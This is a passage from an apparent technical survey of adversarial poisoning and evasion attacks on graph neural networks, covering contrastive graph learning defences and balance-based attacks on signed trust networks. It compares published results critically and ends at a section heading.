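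GIN and GraphCL are a fairer comparison than the GCN and AD-GCL, which show the most striking contrast but differ in their networks as well as their training. GIN and GraphCL had the same depth, width, learning rate and number of training passes. GraphCL lost more accuracy than GIN on all three datasets, by about 9, 7 and 1 percentage points. On PROTEINS and DD, however, the two models' accuracies under attack differed by less than the variation between runs. These results are good evidence that contrastive training did not help, but much weaker evidence that it did harm.

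AD-GCL's result is surprising at first because its training already includes an adversary, but that adversary can only delete edges, so the encoder never has to handle false ones. The adversary is a second network that gives each edge a probability of surviving in an altered copy of the graph. To discard redundant information, training adjusts this network so that the copy shares as little information as possible with the original, and adjusts the encoder to match the two anyway.

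The second task was node classification, again with 5 per cent of edges changed:

| Model | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, with labels | 23.5 | 25.5 | 24.3 |
| GraphCL | 24.0 | 21.9 | 27.3 |
| GCA | 22.1 | 27.5 | 27.8 |
| DGI | 9.1 | 7.5 | 5.3 |

GraphCL and GCA lost about as much accuracy as the GCN, but DGI (Deep Graph Infomax) lost far less. DGI corrupts the node features and trains the encoder to distinguish real nodes from corrupted ones by comparing each with a summary of the whole graph. It leaves the edges alone and does not match two altered copies of the graph, so the one contrastive model that held up was not trained to ignore edge changes. This weakens the original argument. Network size does not explain the difference, since GraphCL had the same depth and width as DGI on Cora and Citeseer. Guerranti and colleagues suspect that the training objective is responsible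 but did not test this. An attack shows only that accuracy can fall at least so far, so their attacks may also simply work badly on DGI.

They also tested OGB-arXiv, a citation network of 169,343 papers, and concluded that contrastive models were more robust there than the GCN. That conclusion is reliable only for DGI, which lost 11.5 per cent, because the paper gives conflicting figures for the GCN and GraphCL. Its main results give losses of 82.7 per cent for the GCN and 72.7 per cent for GraphCL, but its appendix gives 27.3 and 41.8 per cent, which would make GraphCL less robust than the GCN.

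All of these are evasion attacks, so the results do not settle what happens under poisoning.

### What changes under poisoning

A contrastive model trained on a poisoned graph makes both of its copies from that graph. At GCA's usual dropping rates of 0.3 and 0.4, a false edge has a 42 per cent chance of appearing in both copies and only a 12 per cent chance of being missing from both. Random dropping removes genuine edges just as often, so the share of false ones stays about the same. Training then pulls together two embeddings that both reflect the attacker's changes.

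*Adversarial Graph Contrastive Learning with Information Regularization* (Feng, Jing and colleagues, 2022) gives the most direct comparison with supervised training. Feng, Jing and colleagues hid 20 per cent of the features and used Metattack to change 20 per cent of the edges before training. On Cora, accuracy fell from 84.1 to 80.0 per cent for the supervised GCN and from 83.4 to 78.6 per cent for the contrastive model, GRACE. On Citeseer, both fell from about 69 to about 63 per cent. Contrastive training with random copies again gave no protection.

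These losses are suspiciously small for a 20 per cent budget. When Zhu and colleagues ran Metattack on Cora with the same budget, GRACE's accuracy dropped to 41.2 per cent. The choice of labelled nodes may account for much of the difference. Zhu and colleagues gave Metattack access to the split between training and test nodes, while Feng and colleagues (2022) averaged their results over 20 random splits. Metattack concentrates its changes around labelled nodes, so choosing a different labelled set after the attack would weaken it.

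DGI stands out less under poisoning. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, DGI and GRACE both had 81.0 per cent accuracy on the clean Cora graph. A 5 per cent Metattack reduced DGI to 73.4 per cent and GRACE to 72.5 per cent. At 20 per cent, DGI had a larger lead over GRACE, but MVGRL, a contrastive method that compares the graph with a smoothed version of itself, did better than both.

### Training on adversarial copies

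If random changes are too mild, a model can be trained on harmful ones instead. *Towards Robust Graph Contrastive Learning* (Jovanović, Faber and colleagues, 2021) does this with a method called GROC. It masks random features in two copies of the graph and runs the model once to get a gradient for each edge. It then makes the edge deletions and additions that should raise the contrastive loss the most, and trains on the result. To limit the number of possible additions, it processes ten nodes at a time and adds edges only between those nodes and one another's neighbourhoods.

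In a test of GROC, Nettack ran as an evasion attack and could make one to five changes for each of 40 target nodes. With five changes on Cora, GROC classified 37.5 per cent of targets correctly, compared with 23.5 per cent for GRACE and 26.0 per cent for a supervised GCN. A variant of GRACE that chose its deletions by gradient but added no edges classified 27.5 per cent correctly, so the edges GROC adds probably account for most of its advantage over GRACE.

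GROC had no advantage with five changes on Citeseer, where it scored 30.0 per cent and GRACE 30.5. It also lowered accuracy on the clean Cora graph from 81.6 to 77.0 per cent and took about ten times as long to train. Nettack computed its changes on an ordinary GCN, so the changes did not target weaknesses particular to GROC.

ARIEL, the method that Feng and colleagues (2022) proposed, keeps the two random copies $G_1$ and $G_2$ and adds a third, adversarial one, $G_3$. It samples 500 nodes and uses five steps of PGD to alter their features and edges, with a cap of 10 per cent on the edges, so as to raise the contrastive loss. The full loss is

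$$L = C(G_1, G_2) + a\,C(G_1, G_3) + b\,P.$$

Here $C$ is the contrastive loss between two copies, and $a$ and $b$ are weights. The penalty $P$ keeps training stable. Two altered copies of a node should not resemble each other more than they resemble the original, so $P$ averages

$$\max\{0,\; 2\,s(h_i^1, h_i^2) - s(h_i^1, h_i) - s(h_i^2, h_i)\}$$

over all nodes, where $h_i$ is the embedding in the original graph, $h_i^1$ and $h_i^2$ are those in the copies, and $s$ is similarity. Without this term, training could collapse on Amazon-Photo, a network of products that people often buy together.

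In the Metattack test described above, ARIEL scored 80.3 per cent on Cora, about the same as the supervised GCN. On Citeseer it beat GRACE by 69.1 per cent to 63.2. But ARIEL was already 3.3 points ahead on the clean graph, so roughly half of that lead reflects better embeddings in general.

Zhu and colleagues then tested ARIEL against their stronger version of the attack. On Cora, ARIEL scored 6.5 points higher than GRACE with 10 per cent of edges changed, but only 2.5 points higher with 20 per cent changed. On Cora-ML with 20 per cent changed, ARIEL scored 28.5 per cent, below GRACE's 31.6 per cent.

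Their explanation is that adversarial training suits evasion, where the starting graph is clean. If the graph is poisoned, the method adds more harmful edges to the attacker's and moves the training copies further from the true graph. This fits with the lead disappearing as the attack grows, although the experiments do not isolate the cause.

*Similarity Preserving Adversarial Graph Contrastive Learning* (2023) offers a partial answer with SP-AGCL, which trains on four copies of the graph. Two are altered at random, and a third is altered adversarially, using a gradient method like CLGA's. The fourth ignores the original edges and links each node to the nodes with the most similar features, so an attacker who can change only edges cannot alter it.

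In *Edge Self-Adversarial Augmentation Enhances Graph Contrastive Learning Against Neighborhood Inconsistency*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran SP-AGCL with and without the feature-based copy. Removing it lowered accuracy from 57.0 to 52.7 per cent on Chameleon, a network in which linked pages often belong to different classes, but only from 84.8 to 84.3 on Cora. This suggests the copy helps more where edges predict class poorly. Neither graph had been attacked, so the comparison is only indirect evidence about attacks.

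Chen and colleagues also argue that existing adversarial copies target the wrong effect. Raising the contrastive loss mainly pushes a node's two embeddings apart, whereas a false edge does harm by mixing in the wrong neighbour. Their method, EDA-GCL, therefore makes its copies by contrasting neighbours.

For an edge between $u$ and $v$, a small network computes one weight from the embeddings in the order $[z_u; z_v]$ and another from $[z_v; z_u]$. The larger weight goes into one copy of the graph, and the other copy omits the edge. The part of the model that makes the copies trains to maximise the difference between the two orderings, which is simply a measure of how unlike the neighbours are:

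$$\big\|[z_u; z_v] - [z_v; z_u]\big\|^2 = 2\,\|z_u - z_v\|^2.$$

The encoder then has to match each node across two copies that share no edges, which should make it less dependent on any single neighbour.

EDA-GCL works only with existing edges, so it needs much less computation than methods that calculate a gradient for every pair of nodes. One training pass on PubMed took 0.55 seconds, compared with 22.3 for SP-AGCL and 28.1 for ARIEL. But like AD-GCL, it never trains on added edges.

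Chen and colleagues tested EDA-GCL on ready-made Metattack versions of Cora and PubMed, as both poisoning and evasion, and on graphs with random edges added, up to 100 per cent of the original number. They report a steady advantage over earlier adversarial methods, but show it only as curves. They give exact figures only for clean graphs, where EDA-GCL reached 85.6 per cent on Cora, compared with 84.1 for GRACE, and 69.7 on Chameleon, compared with 48.1. They treat Chameleon as a naturally noisy graph, but naturally misleading edges are a weaker test than edges chosen to defeat a particular model. The ready-made attack graphs have the same limitation, because they were not computed to defeat EDA-GCL.

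### Cleaning the graph during training

A defender who expects poisoning can instead try to remove the false edges. Zhu and colleagues replace one of the two random copies with a sanitised one. Their method, GCHS, learns a removal probability for each edge, with a cap on the total so that it does not delete the whole graph. It adds the following penalty to the contrastive loss:

$$\eta \cdot \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\left\|\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{d_i}} - \frac{x_j}{\sqrt{d_j}}\right\|^2.$$

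Here $A$ contains the edges that survive in the sanitised copy, $x_i$ holds the features of node $i$, and $d_i$ is its number of edges. An edge between nodes with unlike features increases the penalty, so training raises the probability of removing it. Deletion is binary, so GCHS uses a smooth approximation to obtain gradients. It sets $\eta$ without labels, by checking how cleanly the embeddings divide the graph into groups, whereas ARIEL uses labelled validation nodes to choose its settings.

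The accuracy of several contrastive methods on Cora under Metattack was as follows:

| Method | No attack | 5% of edges | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 81.0 | 72.5 | 65.4 | 41.2 |
| GCA | 82.1 | 73.8 | 70.3 | 46.0 |
| DGI | 81.0 | 73.4 | 68.0 | 51.4 |
| MVGRL | 82.9 | 75.7 | 71.1 | 57.3 |
| ARIEL | 81.1 | 74.9 | 71.9 | 43.7 |
| GCHS | 80.0 | 78.8 | 75.9 | 68.8 |

GCHS lost one to three points of accuracy on the clean graph but was 25 points more accurate than ARIEL under the heaviest attack. Its advantage under CLGA was smaller, and at a budget of 20 per cent it reached 76.8 per cent, compared with 73.1 for GRACE. GCHS failed on WikiCS, a network of Wikipedia articles about computer science, where Metattack reduced its accuracy from 78.0 to 36.5 per cent and that of GRACE to 23.2.

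Zhu and colleagues support the design with a theorem that Metattack and CLGA both reduce the mutual information between the graph and its embeddings, which is how much can be learned about one from the other. The proof does not establish this for CLGA, because it shows only that the attack reduces a lower bound on mutual information, and mutual information can rise while that bound falls. For example, the bound could drop from 5 to 4 while the true value rises from 6 to 7.

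Training GCHS without each part of its loss in turn showed that both parts helped, but the feature penalty helped more than the contrastive loss against Metattack. Most of the protection therefore seems to come from comparing features, which a supervised model could also do.

Raw features have another advantage over learned embeddings for finding false edges. A GCN trained on a poisoned graph averages the two ends of a false edge, so their embeddings become similar and the edge looks genuine. Feng, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Self-Refining Normal Graph Structures for Robust Defense against Unsupervised Adversarial Attacks*, found that genuine and false edges in a poisoned Cora graph had very similar distributions of embedding similarity. Their defence uses two stages to avoid this problem.

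The first stage looks for nodes that do not fit their surroundings. For each node, it samples a nearby part of the graph by random walk and trains a model to tell the node's own neighbourhood from another node's. The model embeds the node itself from its features alone, so false edges cannot affect that embedding. Nodes that match their own neighbourhood poorly get high anomaly scores. The defence adds up the scores of each edge's two nodes and deletes the edges with the highest totals.

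This also removes many genuine edges, so the second stage tries to recover them. It trains DGI on the reduced graph and puts back a random group of deleted edges. It keeps the group if the estimated mutual information between graph and embeddings falls by less than 0.0005, and removes it otherwise. The defence then continues training DGI on the accepted graph and repeats the process.

Feng and colleagues (2025) tested this mainly with PGD as a poisoning attack. With 5 per cent of Cora's edges changed, their defence scored 77.3 per cent and plain DGI 72.3. At 40 per cent, the scores were 59.2 and 49.9. STRG, the best rival defence, scored 75.6 and 57.0 at those two levels, about 2 points below the new defence. On PubMed at 40 per cent, the new defence scored only 43.6 per cent. It also outperformed its rivals under Metattack and random changes on Cora and Citeseer.

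In *Self-supervised Adversarial Purification for Graph Neural Networks*, Lee and Park (2025) train a separate model, without labels, to repair a graph before any classifier uses it.

The main gap in this evidence is adaptive poisoning, in which the attacker takes the defence into account. Zhu and colleagues and Feng and colleagues (2025) both used standard attacks that do not. An attacker who knew about GCHS could add only edges that link papers of different classes with similar vocabulary, which would add little to the GCHS penalty. Against the two-stage defence, the attacker could favour nodes with low anomaly scores, or add enough edges around a node to change what counts as its normal neighbourhood. Apart from the mild test of EdgePruner, no one appears to have published an adaptive attack on a contrastive defence.

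## Attacking the balance of signed networks

Models that predict the signs in a network of trust and distrust rely heavily on a regularity that social psychologists call balance. Most attacks on these models disturb balance, some deliberately and some as a side effect.

### Balance theory

The psychologist Fritz Heider proposed in 1946 that two people tend to like each other if they share an attitude towards a third party, and to dislike each other if they do not. Cartwright and Harary later restated this idea for graphs, as Vaccario, Górski and colleagues (2026) recount in *Structural balance in complex networks*. A triangle is balanced if the product of its three signs is positive, that is, if it has an even number of negative links.

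| Signs in the triangle | Example | Product | Balanced? |
|---|---|---|---|
| + + + | Three friends | +1 | Yes |
| + + − | Two enemies with a common friend | −1 | No |
| + − − | Two friends with a common enemy | +1 | Yes |
| − − − | Three mutual enemies | −1 | No |

A perfectly balanced network, in which every closed loop is balanced, is either a single group of friends or two factions that are friendly internally and hostile to each other.

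Real networks are only partly balanced. The balance degree, or share of balanced triangles, follows from the signed adjacency matrix $A$:

$$D_3 = \frac{\mathrm{Tr}(A^3) + \mathrm{Tr}(|A|^3)}{2\,\mathrm{Tr}(|A|^3)}.$$

Here $|A|$ is the same matrix with the signs removed, and $\mathrm{Tr}$ is the sum of the diagonal entries. The diagonal of $|A|^3$ counts the walks that leave a node and return to it in three steps. The diagonal of $A^3$ counts the same walks, each multiplied by the product of its signs. Each triangle contributes six walks, because a walk can start at any of three nodes and go in either direction. With $B$ balanced and $U$ unbalanced triangles, $\mathrm{Tr}(A^3) = 6(B-U)$ and $\mathrm{Tr}(|A|^3) = 6(B+U)$, so the formula reduces to $B/(B+U)$.

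Zhou and colleagues (2023) measured balance degrees of 0.85 to 0.9 in four networks researchers often use to test sign prediction. These are the trading platforms Bitcoin-Alpha and Bitcoin-OTC, the consumer review site Epinions, and the technology news site Slashdot, where users mark each other as friends or foes.

Such figures need a baseline, since a network with few negative links has mostly balanced triangles anyway. If each sign were independently positive with probability $p$, the expected balance degree would be $\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + (2p-1)^3\right)$. For Slashdot, where 75 per cent of links are positive, the expected value is 0.56, so its users show a real tendency towards balance. For Bitcoin-Alpha, where 94 per cent are positive, it is 0.83, and the measured value is hardly higher. Vaccario and colleagues argue that conclusions about balance depend on the measure and the baseline.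 They find the evidence strongest for individual triangles and weakest for whole networks.

### How sign predictors use balance

The averaging in an ordinary GCN makes no sense if some of a node's neighbours are enemies. SGCN, the first GNN for signed networks, gives each node two vectors instead, one for friends and one for enemies. At each layer after the first, node $i$ collects

$$t_i^{\text{pos}} = \mathrm{AGG}\big(h_j^{\text{pos}} \text{ for } j \in N_i^+,\;\; h_j^{\text{neg}} \text{ for } j \in N_i^-\big),$$

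$$t_i^{\text{neg}} = \mathrm{AGG}\big(h_j^{\text{neg}} \text{ for } j \in N_i^+,\;\; h_j^{\text{pos}} \text{ for } j \in N_i^-\big),$$

and combines each result with its own previous vector. $N_i^+$ and $N_i^-$ are the neighbours that $i$ trusts and distrusts, and AGG is an aggregation such as an average. The friend vector thus takes in the friends of friends and the enemies of enemies, while the enemy vector takes in the enemies of friends and the friends of enemies.

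This works well in balanced triangles. But suppose Ann trusts Bob and Carol, while Bob distrusts Carol. Carol's information goes into Ann's friend vector directly and into her enemy vector through Bob, so the two vectors no longer separate friends from enemies. Zhou and colleagues (2023) cite an earlier proof that signed GNNs cannot learn accurate representations from unbalanced triangles.

Other models also use balance theory. SNEA adds attention to a scheme like SGCN's so that it can give neighbours different weights, and SDGNN includes balance in its training loss. If all these models need balanced triangles, an attacker who destroys balance should be able to damage them without knowing which one the victim uses.

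### Hiding signs from a similarity score

The earliest attacks targeted simpler predictors with no trainable weights. *Adversarial analysis of similarity-based sign prediction* (Godziszewski, Waniek and colleagues, 2024) builds on a 2021 conference paper by the same six researchers. In it, an attacker tries to hide the signs of certain target links from an analyst by erasing the signs of up to $k$ other links. For example, a group of traders might withdraw some of their ratings to conceal whom they trust.

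The analyst predicts each hidden sign from the signed common neighbourhood,

$$\mathrm{SCN}(u,v) = |c_s(u,v)| - |c_d(u,v)|.$$

The set $c_s$ contains the people towards whom $u$ and $v$ have the same attitude, and $c_d$ contains those towards whom they have opposite attitudes. A positive score predicts trust. The score applies balance theory by counting triangles, since the predicted sign is the one that balances most of the triangles that include the link.

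Godziszewski and colleagues proved that finding the best signs to erase is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Suppose the attacker wants to hide the links Ann–Bob, Bob–Carol and Bob–Dan, and each pair's only common neighbour is a hub whom all four trust. Erasing the sign between the hub and Bob reduces all three scores to zero. To hide many such pairs with $k$ erasures, the attacker has to find $k$ people such that every pair includes at least one of them. This is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-hard.

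The result offers little protection in practice. Bringing scores based on common neighbours near zero is hard because of the number of targets, so an attacker with only a few links to hide can find the best erasures even in a large network. A small budget does not generally make the problem similarly easy. The signed Katz measure, which counts balanced and unbalanced paths of every length, is harder to attack because reducing its score is NP-hard even for a single target.

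Approximate methods also work. One of them, the Tally heuristic, counts how many target scores each erasure would move in the desired direction, subtracts the number it would move the wrong way, and erases the sign with the highest result. In networks of 500 nodes, where Godziszewski and colleagues could find the best answer by exhaustive search, Tally achieved at least 80 per cent of the possible effect for the targets with the highest scores. It did much worse for targets chosen at random, falling to about 15 per cent in one kind of random network. Tally also beat random erasure on real networks of up to 137,740 users. Godziszewski and colleagues measured changes in the scores but did not report how many predictions became wrong.

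### FlipAttack

Zhu, Michalak and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Secrecy-Aware Attacks Against Trust Prediction in Signed Social Networks*, attacked predictors that learn from data. Their attacker knows the network and the predictor, and flips signs instead of erasing them to make as many predictions wrong as possible.

The two chosen predictors, FeXtra and POLE, use balance at different scales. FeXtra describes each link by nine numbers and passes them to a logistic regression, which estimates the probability that the link is positive. Four of the numbers count the positive and negative links of the two people, and a fifth counts their common neighbours. The other four count those neighbours separately for each combination of signs on their links to the two people. POLE works at the level of communities, using random walks that keep track of signs to infer whether two people belong to the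 same faction or to opposing ones.

Like Metattack, the attack solves a bilevel optimisation problem and uses the model's predictions in place of the labels the attacker does not know.

One version of FlipAttack computes the gradient back through training, as Metattack does. Another replaces FeXtra's logistic regression with a linear regression, whose best weights can be calculated directly from a formula, so the attacker has only one optimization problem to solve. The second version did more damage in almost all cases, and on Bitcoin-Alpha it took 0.5 seconds per flip, compared with 4 seconds for the first.

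On Bitcoin-Alpha, flipping 10 per cent of signs reduced FeXtra's AUC to 0.50, no better than guessing. POLE's AUC fell to the same level with 5 per cent flipped.

Both attacks were easy to detect at first. Changing 1 to 5 per cent of the signs sometimes shifted the network's balance visibly, although each node kept the same number of links. Zhu and colleagues (2022) trained detectors only on clean graphs, and the one that used measures of balance distinguished clean from poisoned graphs with AUCs of 0.94 and 0.98 for the two attacks.

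An attacker can make the attack much less conspicuous by giving up a little damage. Versions that also limited the disturbance to balance left the victims' AUC between 0.50 and 0.53, but made the detectors much less reliable. In the best case for the attacker, the balance-based detector did no better than guessing. These tests may overestimate how well the detectors would work in use, because they were evaluated on the same 600 clean graphs they were trained on. On the other hand, Zhu and colleagues did not retrain the detectors to recognise the less conspicuous attacks, which might have helped.

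The attack also damaged models it was not designed for. When Zhu and colleagues retrained SGCN and SNEA on the poisoned graphs, AUC fell by as much as 36.8 per cent.

These results cast some doubt on balance as the explanation for the damage, since POLE could fail completely on a network whose balance looked normal. Zhu and colleagues also tested a simple method that repeatedly flips whichever sign destroys the most balanced triangles, and it did clearly less damage to FeXtra and POLE than FlipAttack did.

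### Balance-attack

That simple method is still attractive to an attacker who cannot see the model, and Zhou and colleagues (2023) developed much the same idea into an attack on signed GNNs. Their balance-attack replaces the two-level problem with the single aim of minimising the balance degree.

Flipping a sign does not alter $|A|$, so the only part of the balance degree that changes is $\mathrm{Tr}(A^3)$. Flipping the link between $i$ and $j$ in an undirected network changes the number of balanced triangles by

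$$\Delta B = -A_{ij}\,(A^2)_{ij}.$$

The entry $(A^2)_{ij}$ is the signed common neighbourhood from the previous attack. Multiplying it by the link's sign gives the number of balanced triangles containing the link minus the number of unbalanced ones. Flipping the sign turns each kind into the other, so the best link to flip is the one whose sign agrees most strongly with its signed common neighbourhood.

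The attack uses gradients to find such links:

1. Compute the gradient of the balance degree with respect to every entry of $A$.
2. Keep the existing links whose sign matches the sign of their gradient, since flipping these should lower the balance degree.
3. Flip the one with the largest gradient.
4. Repeat until the budget runs out.

To save time, the 2023 experiments flipped ten links in each round.

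If four people, Ann, Bob, Carol and Dan, all trust one another, the four triangles they form are all balanced. Each link belongs to two of these triangles. Flipping the Ann–Bob link from trust to distrust unbalances Ann–Bob–Carol and Ann–Bob–Dan, so the balance degree falls from 1 to 0.5.

The most damaging second flip is Carol–Dan, the link opposite the first. Both of its triangles are still balanced, so flipping it makes all four triangles unbalanced and lowers the balance degree to 0, although four of the six links are still positive. Each of the other four unflipped links, such as Ann–Carol, belongs to one balanced and one unbalanced triangle, so flipping it would break one and repair the other. An attacker who picked the second link at random would choose Carol–Dan only one time in five.

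The full problem is difficult because a link usually belongs to many triangles, so one flip can balance some while unbalancing others. Finding the best set of flips is NP-hard, and flipping the best link at each step does not guarantee the best result overall.

### Results on four networks

Zhou and colleagues (2023) compared balance-attack with flipping the same number of signs at random. Random flips to 20 per cent of links did not lower the balance degree below about 0.65. The attack lowered it to between 0.35 and 0.55 by flipping 5 per cent of links, and to about 0.1 by flipping 20 per cent. Zhou and colleagues (2024) give the exact values at 20 per cent as 0.11 for Bitcoin-Alpha, 0.09 for Bitcoin-OTC, 0.15 for Slashdot and 0.22 for Epinions.

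The gap arises because flipping each sign with probability $q$ multiplies the expected product of a triangle's signs by $(1-2q)^3$, which is 0.216 at 20 per cent. Random flipping therefore pulls the balance degree towards one half, but on average never takes a mostly balanced network below it. A balance degree of 0.1 means that nine triangles in ten are unbalanced. No ordinary source of error would produce that pattern, and a defender who computed the balance degree would notice it at once.

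To measure the damage, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained models on 80 per cent of the links and tested them on the rest. The attack was too slow for the full Slashdot and Epinions networks, so they used samples of 2,000 nodes. The table gives the AUC before and after balance-attack with 20 per cent of signs flipped:

| Model | Bitcoin-Alpha | Bitcoin-OTC | Slashdot | Epinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
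| SGCN | 0.80 → 0.65 | 0.83 → 0.70 | 0.82 → 0.63 | 0.78 → 0.69 |
| SDGNN | 0.86 → 0.72 | 0.90 → 0.76 | 0.89 → 0.70 | 0.86 → 0.76 |
| SGCL | 0.85 → 0.69 | 0.89 → 0.74 | 0.88 → 0.66 | 0.85 → 0.71 |
| UGCL | 0.86 → 0.72 | 0.89 → 0.77 | 0.89 → 0.69 | 0.87 → 0.77 |

The most informative case is UGCL, a contrastive model that makes altered copies of the graph by changing its Laplacian, a matrix derived from the adjacency matrix. UGCL does not explicitly use balance theory, yet its AUC fell by 0.14 on average, about as much as that of SGCN, which uses the theory in every layer. The AUC of the noise-tolerant RSGNN also fell, by 0.08 to 0.20.

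These tests give the attacker a large budget. Twenty per cent of Bitcoin-Alpha's links is more than 4,800 ratings, and balance-attack assumes that the attacker can change any link in the network. A real trader can change only the ratings given by accounts they control, which is why Godziszewski and colleagues restrict their attacker to a chosen subset of links. With 5 per cent of signs flipped, UGCL's AUC on Bitcoin-Alpha was still 0.83.

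### Random flips also do harm

Zhou and colleagues (2024) conclude from the results for UGCL that disrupting balance exposes a fundamental weakness of many architectures. This is plausible, since a model can learn from the data that enemies of enemies are usually friends without being designed to. A simpler explanation is that the signs of the training links are also the labels the model learns to predict. Flipping a fifth of them makes those labels wrong as well as unbalancing the network, and wrong labels would harm any model.

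Random flips give the same number of wrong answers while disturbing balance much less, so they make a useful control. The 2023 paper leaves out AUC on the grounds that it is misleading when most links are positive, whereas Zhu and colleagues (2022) chose AUC for exactly that reason. The 2024 paper gives AUC for the attack but not for random flips, so the comparison has to rely on F1 scores. The table shows the macro-F1 with no flips, with 20 per cent of signs flipped at random, and with 20 per cent flipped by balance-attack:

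| Network | SDGNN | SGCL | UGCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin-Alpha | 0.71 / 0.61 / 0.51 | 0.71 / 0.60 / 0.53 | 0.74 / 0.62 / 0.54 |
| Bitcoin-OTC | 0.75 / 0.66 / 0.54 | 0.77 / 0.61 / 0.57 | 0.78 / 0.70 / 0.59 |
| Slashdot | 0.72 / 0.70 / 0.57 | 0.69 / 0.56 / 0.50 | 0.74 / 0.63 / 0.59 |
| Epinions | 0.71 / 0.67 / 0.64 | 0.72 / 0.57 / 0.59 | 0.69 / 0.64 / 0.65 |

Across the twelve cases, random flips caused about 60 per cent as much loss as balance-attack. On Epinions, they harmed SGCL and UGCL slightly more than the attack did.

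On the two bitcoin networks, carefully chosen flips harmed SGCN about as much as random flips did, although SGCN should be the most sensitive to a loss of balance. On Bitcoin-Alpha, its macro-F1 was 0.67 with no flips, 0.50 after random flips and 0.47 under the attack.

The exceptions on Epinions arise partly because the attack and random flips cause different kinds of error. For SGCL, the published scores imply an F1 on negative links of 0.22 after random flips and 0.34 under the attack, while its F1 on positive links was 0.92 and 0.84. The attacked model was therefore worse at recognising trust than the model trained on random flips, but better at recognising distrust. Micro-F1 mostly reflects trust, and by that measure the attack did much more damage, lowering the score to 0.74, compared with 0.85 after random flips.

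The damage also does not follow the balance degree closely as the budget grows. On Bitcoin-OTC, the first 10 per cent of flips lowered the balance degree to 0.21 and reduced UGCL's AUC by 0.062. The next 10 per cent lowered the balance degree only to 0.09 but reduced the AUC by another 0.067. SGCN's AUC fell by 0.075 and then by 0.053, so the returns did diminish, but much less than the fall in balance would suggest.

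Zhu and colleagues designed FlipAttack for FeXtra and POLE, but Zhou and colleagues (2024) ran it against nine models. With the same budget, it produced a lower AUC than balance-attack in 33 of 36 combinations of model and network. For example, UGCL's AUC on Bitcoin-Alpha fell to 0.63 under FlipAttack and 0.72 under balance-attack. Targeting the errors of a trained predictor, even one that is not the model under attack, therefore seems to work better than targeting balance.

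Zhou and colleagues (2024) also give a theoretical account based on mutual information. Flipping signs does not change which nodes are linked, so an attacker can reduce only the information that the observed signs provide about the true signs beyond what the links already provide. This argument is correct, but it applies equally to random flips, so it does not show that balance is the best target.

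The experiments support balance-attack as a low-compute method for an attacker who cannot see the model, and it usually does more harm than flipping signs at random. They give much weaker support to the idea that signed GNNs fail because the graph's triangles have become unbalanced.

### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

Recent work on signed networks has looked at other kinds of attack. *Adversarial Signed Graph Learning with Differential Privacy* (2025) concerns privacy and describes signed models as vulnerable to user-linkage attacks. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability Analysis of Signed Graphs under Structural Perturbations*, study evasion and ask how far an edge change moves a model's embeddings.

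Zhang and Zhang analyse two simple filters, which are the building blocks of many signed models. The simpler one multiplies the features by the signed adjacency matrix, so each node adds up the features of its friends and subtracts those of its enemies. If a friend has a feature value of 1, deleting the link changes the sum by 1, whereas flipping the link's sign changes it by 2. They measure the squared change, so a flip counts four times as much as a deletion.

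Nearby flips also interact. Turning two of a node's friends, each with a feature value of 1, into enemies changes the node's sum by 4. The squared change is 16, twice the total if the two flips were at separate nodes. If one link turns from positive to negative and the other from negative to positive, the changes cancel. The most harmful set of flips therefore depends on the neighbours' features as well as the signs, and the balance degree does not measure features.

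Zhang and Zhang used this analysis to design an attack and compared it with three alternatives, one of which directly aims to unbalance the network. They trained a link predictor on clean data, froze it, and changed 5 per cent of the edges in a synthetic network, a bitcoin trust network and a network of highland tribes. Their attack reduced AUC the most on all three. The effect on balance was mixed, especially on the bitcoin network, so they concluded that changes in polarity do not fully explain the instability.

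On the synthetic two-community network, the attack's changes tended to make links positive within each community and negative between them. These damaging changes made the network more polarised, and so closer to the two hostile factions described by balance theory. The network had only 50 nodes, and the predictor was never retrained on the altered graph. Retraining could reduce the damage, because flips that fit the existing factions might also help a new model learn them.

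## Why restoring balance does not restore a signed network

The obvious defence against an attack that destroys balance is to restore it. Defenders of unsigned graphs often adjust the edges to learn a cleaner graph while they train the model. Zhou and colleagues (2024) adapted this idea to signed networks with a method they call balance learning. It keeps every link but changes the signs step by step to make the balance degree as high as possible.

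They tested it with SGCN after balance-attack, which flips the signs that do most to lower the balance degree. On Bitcoin-Alpha with 20 per cent of signs flipped, the repair raised the balance degree from 0.11 to 0.96. But the share of signs that matched the clean network fell from 80 to 64 per cent, and SGCN's AUC fell from 0.653 to 0.615. The table shows the values before and after the repair in all eight tests:

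| Network | Signs flipped | Balance degree | Signs matching clean network | AUC of SGCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin-Alpha | 10% | 0.20 → 0.99 | 90% → 85% | 0.692 → 0.696 |
| Bitcoin-Alpha | 20% | 0.11 → 0.96 | 80% → 64% | 0.653 → 0.615 |
| Bitcoin-OTC | 10% | 0.21 → 0.96 | 90% → 79% | 0.751 → 0.732 |
| Bitcoin-OTC | 20% | 0.09 → 0.93 | 80% → 65% | 0.698 → 0.669 |
| Slashdot | 10% | 0.23 → 0.94 | 90% → 84% | 0.690 → 0.667 |
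| Slashdot | 20% | 0.15 → 0.90 | 80% → 68% | 0.634 → 0.609 |
| Epinions | 10% | 0.39 → 0.94 | 90% → 89% | 0.739 → 0.725 |
| Epinions | 20% | 0.22 → 0.91 | 80% → 76% | 0.689 → 0.682 |

Repair helped only once, on Bitcoin-Alpha at 10 per cent, and the gain of 0.005 could easily be chance. In every test, it introduced more wrong signs than it corrected. These new errors did less harm than the attacker's. On Bitcoin-Alpha, the attacker's 20 per cent of wrong signs lowered SGCN's AUC by 0.147, while the further 16 per cent from the repair lowered it by another 0.038. The higher balance may have offset part of the damage, or the attacker may have chosen links where a wrong sign does more harm.

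Maximum balance is also the wrong target, because the clean networks are not fully balanced. Wu, Ooi and Xu (2025) found in *Toward Robust Signed Graph Learning through Joint Input-Target Denoising* that about 85 per cent of triangles were balanced in the clean Bitcoin-Alpha network and 87 per cent in the clean Bitcoin-OTC network. Balance learning exceeded these levels every time. A defender could reach a balance degree of 1 by marking every link as trust. On Bitcoin-Alpha, 94 per cent of the signs would then match the clean network, but the relabelled network would contain no information about distrust.

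### Many sign patterns, one balance degree

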